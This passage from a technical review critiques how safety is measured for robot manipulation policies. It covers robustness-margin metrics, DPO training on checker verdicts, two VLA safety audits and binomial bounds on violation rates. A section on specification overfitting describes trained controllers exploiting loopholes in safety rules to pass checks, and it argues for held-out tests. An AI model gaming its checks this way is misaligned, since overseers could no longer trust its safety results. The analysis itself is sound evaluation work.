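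The last row of the table avoids both problems. It is the share of violating rollouts multiplied by the AVRV, so it gets closer to zero if violations become rarer or shallower, and compliant rollouts contribute nothing. For the kart's speed rule before retraining, it is −8.0, a much clearer warning than −0.13. Frequent shallow violations and rare deep ones can still produce the same value, so a regulator also needs the satisfaction rate.

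AVRV is undefined when there are no violations, because the calculation would divide by zero. With one violation, it equals the LRV. The retrained kart broke the rule on returning to the track in only 1 of 100 rollouts, so its AVRV for that rule comes from a single run.

### What the lowest value leaves out

LRV is meant to reveal rare disasters that an average would hide, but it can do so only if one happens during the test. Adding rollouts can lower LRV but never raise it, so a developer who tests less will tend to report a better LRV for the same controller. For example, if a controller has a serious violation in one run out of 200, a test with 100 rollouts has a 39% chance of including at least one such run, while a test with 1,000 has a 99% chance. The comparison between the original and retrained controllers is fair in this respect because each had 100 rollouts.

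LRV can also miss a broad improvement. In the robot tables, the number of rollouts with a sharp-turn violation fell from 91 to 64, but the LRV stayed at −0.03. The number with a lingering violation fell from 55 to 33, but the LRV stayed at −0.23. One bad rollout in each batch was enough to keep the LRV unchanged. For sharp turns, this may be partly because the controller has only five turning speeds, so many violating rollouts may get the same value.

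Sometimes the value has little to do with how bad the violation was. Under the rule on returning to the track, a violation has a value of −19. This number appears to come from how the game labels the ground under the kart. If road and grass each have a numeric label and the predicate compares that label with a threshold, the margin is the difference between two labels. A kart one metre onto the grass and a kart at the far edge of the map would both get −19, and different labels would give a different margin for the same drive.

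*SAFE-SMART* writes the robot's time limit as a rule that the goal must be "reached" within 800 steps, which is either true or false and has no margin. Yet the LRV improved from −1.65 to −0.88, so the program must have used some measured quantity instead, perhaps the robot's remaining distance to the goal. The regulator would need to know which quantity before treating the higher LRV as a less serious failure.

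The same rule also shows why a reader needs the plain counts. The retrained robot reached its goal in 87 of 100 traces but met the time limit in only 54. If both counts describe the same traces, it arrived late in 33 of them. For most users, arriving late is very different from never arriving, and neither is necessarily dangerous.

### Weights, recommendations and mixed units

In the later version, Sakano and colleagues let the regulator or another expert give each rule a weight, since avoiding collisions usually matters more than wear on the wheels. The safety score of a controller π is then

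S(π) = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + w₃M₃

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and Mᵢ is its set of three figures, (TRV, LRV, AVRV). Adding sets of three figures gives another set of three, not a single number. If one controller has a better weighted TRV and another a better weighted LRV, the score alone doesn't say which is safer.

A more serious problem is that the score adds values in different units, although Sakano and colleagues themselves warn against comparing them across rules. With equal weights, the robot's published TRVs give the following totals:

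| Rule | TRV before | TRV after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp turns | −1.43 | −0.45 | 0.98 |
| Time limit | −39.60 | −13.87 | 25.73 |
| Lingering | 2.05 | 10.09 | 8.04 |
| Total | −38.98 | −4.23 | 34.75 |

The time limit accounts for 74% of the improvement, although it is the rule least connected to safety. If the log recorded the distance to obstacles in centimetres instead of metres, the lingering rule would improve by 804 and account for 97%, even though the robot's behaviour would be exactly the same. The weights can correct for this, but each weight would then combine a unit conversion with a judgement of importance, and a reader couldn't separate the two. It is better to put violations on a common severity scale first and then weight them.

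The regulator's sample recommendations have the same problems. The regulator recommends no action if all three figures are near zero, improving the controller if all three are strongly negative, and a closer look at unusual cases if the LRV is far below the AVRV. In the kart example, 70% of rollouts violated the speed rule, but the TRV was close to zero, so the figures don't meet the condition for improving the controller. They don't meet the condition for a closer look either, because the worst violation, −12, was hardly worse than the average one.

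No violation of the robot's sharp-turn rule was deeper than 0.03, so the LRV, the AVRV and the average over all rollouts were all near zero. From these values, a regulator could conclude that the rule needed no action, even though the robot broke it in 91% of its rollouts. The designers noticed the problem because they looked at the rule's satisfaction rate, which was the lowest of the robot's three rules' rates.

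A controller that satisfies a rule by a wide margin fits none of the three categories, because its TRV is far above zero. These categories are only examples, and a regulator could fix them by starting with the satisfaction rate and then using the margins to decide which violations to examine first.

### Checking the headline improvement

The later version states that retraining increased satisfaction rates by an average of 43.8%. The tables give a slightly smaller average of 39.5 percentage points, based on gains of 53, 91, 8, 27, 36 and 22 points for the six rules.

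The difference seems to come from one caption. For sharp turns, the table gives a rise from 9% to 36%, or 27 points, but the caption gives 53%. With 53 in place of 27, the six gains average 43.8. The kart's gain under the speed limit was also 53 points, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong caption. The error is small and doesn't change the direction of the result.

The choice of average matters more. The kart's return to the track improved by 91 points, far more than any of the other five rules, which improved by 29.2 points on average. Averaging over the six rules also gives wheel wear the same importance as lingering near an obstacle, which the weights were supposed to prevent.

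*SAFE-SMART* instead reported relative increases of 300% in the robot's compliance on sharp turns and 1,138% in the kart's return to the track. These figures are large mainly because the starting rates were low. A rise from 1% to 4%, for example, would also be a 300% increase. For waiting to accelerate, *SAFE-SMART* reported a 16% improvement, whereas the later version's rise from 87% to 95% is a relative increase of 9%. The first version also had neither AVRV nor weights, and suggested weighting the rules as future work.

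It does include significance tests for the robot. The p-values were below 0.01 for all three rules, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the tests can't show how much of it came from the new rewards and how much from extra training.

The abstract of the later version also reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation on a real TurtleBot3. However, the hardware section gives no satisfaction rate, and the gain in simulation was exactly 27 points. For the hardware test, Sakano and colleagues halved the robot's speed and placed it in a 2.5 × 2.5 m enclosure, with a goal one metre ahead and one metre to the left. The original controller often failed to reach the goal, and the retrained one succeeded. This is encouraging, but it shows an improvement in reaching a goal rather than in smoothness. The real robot turned more often than the simulated one, so the 36% rate from simulation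 may be too optimistic for the hardware.

### Training directly on the checker's verdicts

In *ROVER*, a person reads the results and decides how to change the reward. Fan and colleagues removed this step in their training experiment and used the checker's verdicts as training data. They started with π0.5, a VLA that already completed nearly every task in LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten tabletop tasks. Ordinary training for success could improve it little, since a success that shoves a neighbouring bowl aside counts as much as one that doesn't.

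For each task, they set aside 20 starting states for training, 20 for testing and 10 for validation. They ran the policy eight times from every training state, which gave 1,600 rollouts. The policy completed the task in 1,577 of them, and 202 of these successes were unsafe, almost always because the robot had moved a bystander object by more than 5 mm.

They then formed 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each with one safe and one unsafe rollout from the same starting state. Because both rollouts started identically and completed the task, only the checker's verdict determined which was better. Thirty-two of the 202 unsafe successes could not be paired because none of the eight attempts from the same starting state was a safe success. The method can make a policy's safer behaviours more frequent, but only if the policy has already shown them at least once.

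The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers originally developed for language models. Let L(e) be the average error with which the policy reproduces the actions in rollout e, and L₀(e) the same error for a frozen copy of the original policy. For a safe rollout e⁺ and an unsafe rollout e⁻, training minimises

log(1 + exp(β[(L(e⁺) − L₀(e⁺)) − (L(e⁻) − L₀(e⁻))])) + λL(e⁺)

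The expression in square brackets compares how the two errors have changed since training began. It is negative if the policy has moved towards the safe rollout relative to the unsafe one. The bracket starts at zero, so the first term starts at log 2, or 0.69. If training lowers the error on the safe rollout by 0.005 and raises it on the unsafe one by 0.005, the bracket becomes −0.01. With β = 200, the value Fan and colleagues used, the first term falls to 0.13.

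A policy could also reduce the first term by getting worse at both rollouts, as long as it got worse faster at the unsafe one. The second term, with λ = 20, discourages this by penalising any error on the safe rollout. In trial runs with β at 500 and 1,000, errors increased on both kinds of rollout, so the paper uses the smaller value.

They repeated the training with three random seeds and compared it with simpler methods that only imitate selected rollouts. They tested every policy on the same 200 episodes.

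| Policy | Task success | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitates random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Imitates random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Imitates the safe successes with the largest margins | 98.5% | 86.5% |
| Imitates mainly safe successes from the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| DPO, seed 0 | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| DPO, seed 1 | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| DPO, seed 2 | 99.0% | 88.5% |
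| DPO, average of the three | 98.7% | 90.8% |

On average, DPO reduced the number of unsafe rollouts from 30 to about 18 out of 200. Imitating safe successes helped much less, and choosing the successes with the largest robustness margins produced only one more safe rollout than choosing them at random. DPO seems to have helped more because it directly contrasts a safe and an unsafe way of doing the same thing. The evidence for this is limited, because each imitation method had only one seed and the three DPO seeds differ by up to 6 points.

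Most of the gain came from the two tasks where the robot picks up a bowl from on top of a ramekin or from beside a cookie box. Unsafe successes on these two tasks fell from 24 with the original policy to 9, 12 and 16 with the three seeds. On the other eight tasks together, the original policy had 5, and the retrained ones had 2, 4 and 6.

A fall in unsafe successes can also hide new failures. With seed 1, unsafe successes fell from 29 to 16, but failed rollouts rose from one to six, and the published rates imply that five of those six were unsafe. The safety rate includes failed rollouts, so its rise from 85.0% to 89.5% is a real improvement on this test, though a smaller one than the fall in unsafe successes alone would suggest.

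The original policy's safety rate also depends strongly on the test conditions. It scored 85.0% here but 75.5% on the same suite in the main audit by Fan and colleagues, which used different starting states and allowed 300 steps per rollout instead of 220. Chance may explain part of this 9.5-point gap, but the gap is larger than the average gain from training, so only the comparison within the same 200 test episodes is meaningful.

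### Whether the rules still test a controller trained on them

Once a developer trains a controller on a set of rules, a good score on those rules is weaker evidence of safety. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines the problem as improving specified metrics in a way that harms the underlying goal or other metrics. The danger arises because a rule doesn't exactly match the hazard it stands for. A robot trained not to move bystander objects by more than 5 mm might learn to pass the check by leaving them alone, by pushing them 4 mm, or by avoiding them on a route that passes over an open laptop.

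Sakano and colleagues argue that designers should have the regulator's specifications during training. This is reasonable, since safety rules are meant to make robots safer. If a formula captured a hazard completely, it wouldn't matter why the robot complied. Training on the rules therefore relies more heavily on the second premise, that the formulas express safety. A controller that wasn't trained on the rules will come across a loophole only by accident, but training on them rewards any behaviour that satisfies the formula, including behaviour that exploits a loophole.

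Developers can overfit without training on the verdicts. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the same metrics can also guide the choice between systems. Suppose the three DPO policies were equally safe, with a true rate of 90.8%, and their test results differed only by chance. The best of the three results, each from 200 independent rollouts, would still average about 92.5%. A company that sold the policy from seed 0 and advertised its 94.5% would probably be overstating the policy's safety. It could avoid this by choosing the seed on one set of starting states and publishing the result on another. Fan and colleagues report all three seeds and their average, so a reader can see the spread.

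The usual protection is to hold out some scenarios, as Fan and colleagues did with their starting states. But this would not reveal a loophole in the rule on bystander objects, because a controller could exploit it just as well from a new starting state.

To find such loopholes, the assessor also has to hold back some rules. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* recommends holding out metrics in controlled splits, so that developers optimise for some metrics and the assessor tests with others. For example, a regulator could give the designer results on displacement and tilt, and use force and grasp stability only in the final test. If the held-out results also improve, the controller has probably become more careful in general. If they get worse while the others improve, the controller has reduced some hazards but increased others.

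A held-out rule has to measure something that the training rules don't already cover. One candidate is the rule on twisting loads that Fan and colleagues added to their existing recordings. On LIBERO-Spatial, three policies violated it in 4.0% to 6.5% of rollouts. Its yes-or-no verdicts correlated only moderately with those of the other rules (at most 0.49), so it flags many rollouts that they miss. However, its robustness values had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89 with those of the rule on peak force, because the simulator derives both from the same contacts. A policy trained to reduce peak force would therefore probably do well on twisting too, and an assessor should not treat the two as independent tests. Twisting would be a more informative check for a policy trained only on displacement.

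The candidate also shows why good held-out rules are scarce. Fan and colleagues could easily calculate the new rule, but they could not justify its threshold. They had taken its value, 87, from the torque limit of the arm's joints, which doesn't apply to the twisting load on a body in contact, so they left the rule out of their safety score. A regulator would need several rules with defensible thresholds just to keep some in reserve.

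Each held-out rule also stops being an independent test once its results influence the design. *ROVER* is meant to run in cycles, and in each one the regulator tells the designer which rules the controller broke. After a few cycles, the designer has had feedback on everything the regulator tested. The regulator can slow this down by keeping some rules for the final decision and reporting only whether the controller passed. A failed controller that is resubmitted needs a new test, because even a result of "failed" gives the designer some information.

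The regulator can publish the hazards and the limits but keep secret the particular formulas, objects and rooms it will use to test them. This would answer manufacturers who could object that they can't be expected to comply with rules they don't know about. A manufacturer would know that its robot must not damage nearby objects, but not whether the final test measures displacement, contact force or the height from which the robot drops things. The preference-training experiment had no test of this kind. Its violations were mostly of one type, and Fan and colleagues say they have not tested whether the improvement carries over to other types of violation or to other tasks.

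## Counting violations, opportunities and severity

Counting violations instead of adding up margins prevents a good run from cancelling a bad one, but the assessor then has to decide what to count and what to divide by. A controller can have fewer violations per rollout than its rival but more per grasp. Fan et al. and Huang et al. made different choices, which strongly affect their conclusions about whether more capable robots are safer.

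### Rates over rollouts

Each rollout either completes its task or fails, and either complies with all applicable rules or violates at least one. Fan and colleagues ran Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA, 900 times in the RoboCasa-365 kitchens. Their published rates imply these counts:

| | Complied | Violated a rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 398 | 339 | 737 |
| Failed | 53 | 110 | 163 |
| Total | 451 | 449 | 900 |

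The safety rate is the share of all rollouts that comply, here 451/900 = 50.1%. The unsafe-success rate is the share of all rollouts that complete the task and violate a rule, here 339/900 = 37.7%. The unsafe share among successes is the same 339 rollouts divided by the number of successes, here 339/737 = 46%.

A controller can lower its unsafe-success rate by failing more often. On LIBERO-Object, a suite of tabletop tasks, the VLA OpenVLA had an unsafe-success rate of 0%, but it violated a rule in 29 of 200 rollouts. In 26 of those, the arm collided with itself. All 29 rollouts failed, so none counted towards the rate. Failing more often doesn't in itself lower the unsafe share among successes, but that measure also leaves out failed rollouts. A robot that breaks a glass does the same damage whether or not it completes the task. Of the three rates, only the safety rate covers every run,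 so it comes closest to what a buyer needs to know. The other two show how often successful runs were unsafe, which success rates alone don't reveal.

### How deep the worst violation was

None of these rates distinguishes a contact force of 201 N from one of 500 N when the limit is 200 N. Fan and colleagues therefore add a Violation Severity Index (VSI). For each rule they set a threshold c and a severe anchor s, a value at which the violation is clearly serious. If ρ is the robustness value, the depth of the violation is

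d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − c|)

For contact force, c is 200 N and s is 400 N:

| Peak force | Robustness value ρ | Depth d |
|---|---|---|
| 150 N | +50 | 0 |
| 201 N | −1 | 0.005 |
| 300 N | −100 | 0.5 |
| 400 N | −200 | 1 |
| 500 N | −300 | 1 |

A rollout's score is the largest depth among its applicable rules, and the VSI is the average score over all rollouts. If four rollouts have peak forces of 150, 150, 201 and 500 N and break no other rule, their VSI is (0 + 0 + 0.005 + 1)/4 = 0.25. The VSI also equals the share of unsafe rollouts (0.5) times their average score (0.5025). Compliant rollouts score zero however large their margins are, so they can't offset unsafe ones as they did in Sakano and colleagues' total. Dividing by the distance to the anchor removes the units, so the average can combine violations measured in newtons and millimetres.

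The common scale depends on the anchors. For a bystander object the threshold is 5 mm and the anchor is 10 mm, so sliding a bowl by 1 cm gets the same score as a 400 N blow, or even a 4,000 N one. Any collision of the arm with itself counts as 1, because the signal is only yes or no. Fan and colleagues say that the anchors do not mark equal amounts of harm, and that the index measures neither real-world risk nor accumulated damage.

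This affects comparisons between settings. In LIBERO's tabletop tasks, 7.1% of rollouts were unsafe successes with the maximum score, compared with 4.5% in the kitchens, although the kitchens had more unsafe successes overall (25.1% against 17.9%). One likely reason is that tabletop violations often involve bystander objects, for which a small push is enough to reach the maximum. The higher rate of maximum scores therefore may not mean that the tabletop robots did more serious damage.

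The index can also appear to contradict the unsafe-success rate because the index includes failed runs. In the kitchens, the VLA π0 had the lowest unsafe-success rate, 12.3%, but the highest VSI, 0.318. Its violations were severe, averaging about 0.57 per unsafe rollout, and most of them happened in failed runs, which the unsafe-success rate leaves out. Rollouts that both failed and violated a rule made up 44% of its total.

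### How long a violation lasted

Time in violation is the share of a rollout's timesteps at which a rule is broken. Fan and colleagues calculated it for rollouts with at least one violation. The table gives the medians.

| Rule | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Movement of bystander objects | 31.1% | 19.6% |
| Tilt of a held object | 7.1% | 17.0% |

Bystander movement lasts by far the longest in LIBERO, mainly because the rule measures an object's distance from its starting place. An object that the robot has pushed aside normally stays in violation until the recording ends, so the duration mostly depends on how early the push happened. A force violation can be brief but serious, since a blow can break something within a single timestep. Duration is informative for tilt. In the median violating kitchen rollout, the longest period of excessive tilt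 was 57 steps, or nearly three seconds, which is long enough to empty a cup.

### Violations per opportunity

A robot that picks up many objects has more chances to drop one. Huang and colleagues therefore divide by the number of triggered events, N. A triggered event is an occasion when a rule becomes active and the robot then fulfils or violates it. They report V/N, where V is the number of violations, and U/N, where U is the number of timesteps in violation. A robot that slips once in 20 grasps has a V/N of 0.05 for the grasp rule, and one that slips once in 2 grasps has a V/N of 0.5.

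This works well for grasps, which are a normal part of the job, but less well for collisions, where the triggering event may itself be a mistake. Huang and colleagues describe the trigger for the collision rule as unintended contact in one passage and as sustained disallowed contact in another. Sustained contact is already the violation, so using it as the trigger would make V/N equal to 1. The worst rate they report is 0.128, so the denominator presumably includes brief unintended touches. If so, when two robots each have one contact lasting more than a second, a robot that bumps into things 20 times in total gets a better score (0.05) than one that does so only twice (0.5).

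V/N is not a probability either, because one event can lead to several violations. For the rule on cross-contamination, it ranged from 1.15 to 1.96. Once the robot touches raw food, it must avoid clean objects, and it can break this obligation repeatedly. The simulated kitchens offer no way to wash, so the obligation never ends. Huang and colleagues attribute these violations to the benchmark rather than the policies, because the contamination comes from the tasks, which put raw food in the scene from the start.

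The overall figure for each policy is the total number of violations divided by the total number of triggered events across all rules, so frequently triggered rules dominate. In the kitchens, a rollout had between 8.3 and 18.8 collision events on average, depending on the policy, but only 1.5 to 2.2 events for the rule that released objects must settle. When Huang and colleagues compared three versions of one policy, the rules on collisions and on safely starting an action accounted for 88% of all triggered events. A policy could therefore get much worse at releasing objects with little change in its overall figure.

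### What the SafeVLA-Bench audit found

Fan and colleagues evaluated 18 policies in LIBERO, a tabletop benchmark, and 9 in RoboCasa-365, a kitchen benchmark. Three policies appear in both, so there are 24 distinct policies and 27 combinations of policy and benchmark. Each policy in LIBERO had 200 rollouts in each of four suites, and each policy in RoboCasa-365 had 50 on each of 18 short tasks, such as opening a drawer, for a total of 22,500 rollouts.

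Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts but violated a rule in 18% to 28% of all rollouts. VLA-Adapter had the highest safety rate, 82.0%, with 97.6% success. The gap between success and safety was widest in the LIBERO-Goal suite, where the 18 policies averaged 94.7% success and 68.3% safety.

The kind of violation varied by task. In LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot picks up a bowl with other objects close by, moving a bystander object made up 76% to 100% of the violations in unsafe successes, depending on the policy. In LIBERO-Goal, excessive force was the most common violation for all but one policy. In the kitchens, most violations in unsafe successes involved force or tilt.

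The nine kitchen policies did much worse:

| Policy | Success | Safety rate | Unsafe-success rate | Unsafe share among successes | VSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 38% | 0.318 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 47% | 0.195 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 56% | 0.268 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 24.0% | 41% | 0.222 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 46% | 0.255 |
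| GR00T N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 24.6% | 46% | 0.253 |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 30.4% | 47% | 0.241 |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 31.1% | 46% | 0.276 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 46% | 0.233 |

Between 38% and 56% of successes violated a rule. These percentages depend heavily on the force limit, and some tasks may be impossible to complete within the rules.

The last five policies started from their own set of random scenes, so they are best compared with one another. Their success rates range from 43.1% to 81.9%, but their safety rates range only from 48.9% to 52.0%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completes far more tasks than GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 but breaks a rule in about as many runs, because unsafe successes rise by 17.7 percentage points while unsafe failures fall by 15.8.

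In the 18,000 rollouts with matched starting scenes, 58% of failures and 22% of successes violated a rule. These figures combine two very different settings: the published rates imply that about 56% of failures and 19% of successes violated a rule on the tabletop, compared with 58% and 46% for the four kitchen policies included. Success was therefore a fairly good sign of a safe run on the tabletop but a poor one in the kitchens. Failed runs may also last longer, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out, which gives it more chances to break a rule.

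### What the SafeManip audit found

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on the 40 LIBERO tasks and five of the seven on 50 kitchen tasks, including long, multi-step ones. They ran each policy 50 times per task, for a total of 26,500 rollouts. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of kitchen rollouts and 3% to 27% of LIBERO rollouts had at least one violation.

Failed rollouts had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones. Extra opportunities for violations alone can't explain this difference, since the metric divides by the number of triggered events. Successful rollouts still had 0.007 to 0.041 violations per event.

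Policies also differed in the kinds of mistakes they made. OpenVLA had the worst collision record, both per event and in time spent in contact, and it did badly on the rules about reaching into cupboards and drawers. The risk from π0 and π0.5 was concentrated in containment, which means getting food or liquid into the intended container. Developers can use such a profile to decide what to improve, since better grasping, for example, would do little for a robot that mainly spills.

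Some mistakes also tended to recur within a rollout. In the kitchens, rollouts that broke the collision rule did so 3.1 to 4.5 times on average. Most other rules were broken only once per violating rollout.

Violations occurred in 12% of rollouts on short kitchen tasks and 60% on the longest ones. More opportunities for violations could explain such a rise even if the risk per opportunity stayed constant. With an independent 3% risk per opportunity, the chance of at least one violation is 11% in a rollout with 4 opportunities and 60% in one with 30.

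However, violations per event also rose, from about 0.03 on short tasks to 0.075 on long ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policies become less reliable as tasks get longer. Part of the increase could instead come from a different mix of rules applying on longer tasks. Suppose 100 ordinary events lead to 3 violations, a rate of 0.03. If a longer task adds 3 contacts with raw food, which lead to an average of 1.5 violations each of the contamination rule, the overall rate becomes 7.5/103, or 0.073, even though the robot handles the ordinary events as well as before. The definition of the combined metric implies that it includes the contamination rule. An assessor could separate the two explanations by comparing short and long tasks one rule at a time.

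The same problem affects the result for plating and serving, where successful rollouts had about 0.10 violations per event, compared with about 0.06 for all rollouts. Huang and colleagues interpret this as robots reaching the goal through unsafe contact. Part of the difference may arise because a robot has to get further into the task before it can carry contamination from food to a clean plate.

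### The same models under different rules

All five kitchen models in the SafeManip audit also appear in the SafeVLA-Bench audit. On short kitchen tasks, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 52% of these models' rollouts on average, while Huang and colleagues found one in 12%. The model versions and scenes may differ somewhat, but the rules differ much more. Fan and colleagues count any contact above 200 N. Huang and colleagues have no force limit, allow contact with the appliance the task involves, and ignore other contacts that last up to a second. If the task involves a microwave, pressing its button with more than 200 N is therefore a violation only under Fan and colleagues' rules.

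Even a policy's rank can change with the rules used. OpenVLA had the worst collision record of the seven policies tested on four LIBERO suites under the rules of Huang and colleagues. Under those of Fan and colleagues, its safety rate on the same suites was 77.4%, almost the same as π0 (77.5%) and π0.5 (77.6%).

### Whether more successful policies are safer

Huang and colleagues conclude that capability and safety are separate, and that on complex tasks the most capable policies can be the least safe per opportunity. They base this partly on a correlation of +0.66 in the kitchens between a policy's success rate and its violations per triggered event, meaning that more successful policies tended to have more violations per event. But the correlation is based on only five policies and is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.23). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.97, so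 the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

On the tabletop, the correlation between success and violations was −0.99 across seven policies, so the more successful policies had fewer violations. This correlation is significant and contradicts the claim that success and violations are separate in general. However, one weak policy may account for much of it. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, OpenVLA succeeded in 69.4% of tabletop rollouts, while the four other policies common to both audits succeeded in 94% to 97%. If the spread was similar here, the coefficient mainly reflects the difference between OpenVLA and the rest.

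In the kitchen result, the correlation rises from +0.40 to +0.66 when Huang and colleagues divide by triggered events, but the division itself may cause the rise. They found that on a given task, policies that trigger more events succeed less, because failing robots retry, grasp again and bump into things. A capable policy therefore tends to have a smaller denominator, which pushes its rate up. This undermines their argument that the rise shows the kitchen result can't be due to capable policies encountering more hazards.

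Fan and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare rankings by success with rankings by safety rate. Across all suites τ was +0.53, mostly because the kitchens lower both success and safety. Within suites it was +0.34, so the more successful of two policies was also the safer one in about two thirds of pairs. The correlation was statistically significant in two of the five suites.

The +0.34 is essentially a tabletop result, because the calculation includes only four kitchen policies, which account for 6 of its 618 pairs. Among the five kitchen policies left out, the more successful policy was the safer one in only 2 of 10 pairs, but their safety rates are so close that this could easily be chance. The two audits therefore agree better than their summaries suggest. More successful policies tend to be somewhat safer on simple tabletop tasks, but neither audit has enough kitchen policies to establish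 a link between success and safety in kitchens, in either direction.

Huang and colleagues' comparison of three versions of GR00T N1.5 gives better evidence, because the versions differed only in their training data. The first was trained on general data, the second on demonstrations of the 50 test tasks, and the third on both. Success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The third version had fewer slips per grasp than the first (0.025 against 0.044) but more containment violations per transfer (0.082 against 0.038).

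Whether the third version counts as safer depends on the denominator:

| Violations divided by | Change from the first version to the third |
|---|---|
| Triggered events | About the same |
| Rollouts | 26% lower |
| Completed tasks | About 76% lower |

The third version triggered 26% fewer events and had 26% fewer violations, so the number of violations per event barely changed. It completed three times as many tasks, so it had far fewer violations per completed task. The first row is the most useful for an engineer trying to improve how the robot handles each situation. The second is the most useful for an owner who asks the robot to try a task once, and the third for an owner who lets it retry until it finishes.

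Among the kitchen policies of Fan and colleagues, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had similar safety rates, but the same calculation shows a difference between them. If each policy retried a task until it succeeded, and every attempt was independent and started from a fresh scene, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 would average 1.1 unsafe attempts per completed task and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would average 0.6. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would have fewer because it succeeded more often and so would need fewer attempts.

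Telling a policy to be careful had little effect. In an exploratory test, Huang and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompt of the GR00T version with both kinds of training. A short instruction reduced success from 43.9% to 26.4% and the violation rate from 71.8% to 69.4%. A long one, which listed the specific hazards, reduced success to 6.9% and the violation rate to 65.1%. The policy gave up most of its usefulness for a slightly better safety record. (The baseline figures differ from those in the training comparison, so they are comparable only within this test.)

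### How other benchmarks combine safety and success

Fan and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, added safety rules to existing tasks. Peng and colleagues, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *LIBERO-Safety*, built new tasks around hazards. The new tasks give the rules more to detect, but their success rates cannot be compared with those on established benchmarks.

Peng and colleagues report the violation rate among rollouts in which the robot touched a relevant object. They also report safe success, the share of rollouts that complete the task without a violation. Training on safe demonstrations raised safe success from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the policy, but it stayed below 2% for every policy in two of the six task families. Standing still can improve a policy's safety rate but not its safe success. However, safe success does not distinguish harmless failures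 from destructive ones.

Cui and colleagues created 75 tasks in five groups, including handing objects to people, steering around a human hand that holds something, and refusing dangerous instructions. They check yes-or-no constraints at every timestep, such as a minimum gap between robot and obstacle. According to Fan and colleagues, safety is part of the success condition in this benchmark. A robot can't succeed by pushing an obstacle aside, but the success rate alone doesn't show whether a failed robot hit something or merely missed its target.

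*OopsieVerse*, which Balaji and colleagues published in 2026, takes a different approach to severity. As Fan and colleagues describe it, the simulator converts force, heat and liquid into damage and gives each object a health score from 0 to 100. A task counts as safely completed only if every object stays above 95. This allows a wine glass and a worktop to have different tolerances, which a single limit of 200 N does not. However, someone has to set each object's damage parameters by hand and build the damage model into the simulator, so the method doesn't work on ordinary recordings.

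*SENTINEL*, published by Zhan and colleagues in 2025, applies temporal logic to an earlier stage of the robot's behaviour. According to Peng and colleagues, it checks an agent's reasoning, its plans and simplified simulated execution. Huang and colleagues point out that it doesn't evaluate the continuous movements of a robot arm. It can detect a plan whose steps are dangerous or in a dangerous order, but not a gripper crushing the cup while carrying out a sound plan.

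## From recorded rollouts to a probability of violation

A violation rate describes past rollouts, but a buyer wants to know about future ones. The fifth premise is that there are enough past rollouts to support an inference about future ones. To test this premise separately from the others, we can assume that each rollout is an independent draw from the conditions the robot will work in, and that the controller stays the same.

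### The exact binomial bound

Let p be the probability that a rollout violates the rules. The chance that n rollouts contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 3%, 100 rollouts would all be clean with a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, and if p were higher, a clean set would be even less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

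For n = 100 this gives 2.95%. For large n, the bound is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If there are k violations, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer violations is 5%. For one violation in 100 rollouts, the equation is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05

and the solution is 4.7%. The retrained kart of Sakano and colleagues, which broke the rule on returning to the track once in 100 rollouts, could therefore break it almost five times as often as the test suggests.

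| Rollouts | Violations | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 0 | 0.0001% |

Hardware tests of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 trials, as Snyder, Badithela and colleagues note in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), so even a test with no violations leaves an upper bound of 5% to 26% on the violation rate. A household robot that does 100 tasks a day would violate a rule three times a day at a rate of 3%, and about once in 27 years at a rate of one in a million. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about three million rollouts without a violation, 133 times the 22,500 in the audit by Fan and colleagues. At one minute per rollout, a single robot would need 5.7 years of continuous operation.

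The 95% means that if assessors always calculate the bound this way, it will be too low in at most 5% of audits. It doesn't mean that this controller's violation rate has a 95% chance of being below 3%, because that would also depend on how plausible different rates were before the test.

To have a good chance of a clean result, a controller must also be much better than the bound. A controller with a true violation rate of 1%, well below the 3% bound, would complete 100 rollouts without a violation only 37% of the time. One that violates a rule once in two million rollouts would complete three million without a violation only 22% of the time.

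### Several rules at once

Fan and colleagues join all the rules that apply to a task into one formula, so each rollout passes or fails as a whole and the assessor needs only one bound. If 100 rollouts satisfy every rule, the 3% bound applies to the probability of breaking at least one. It therefore also applies to each rule individually, without any correction.

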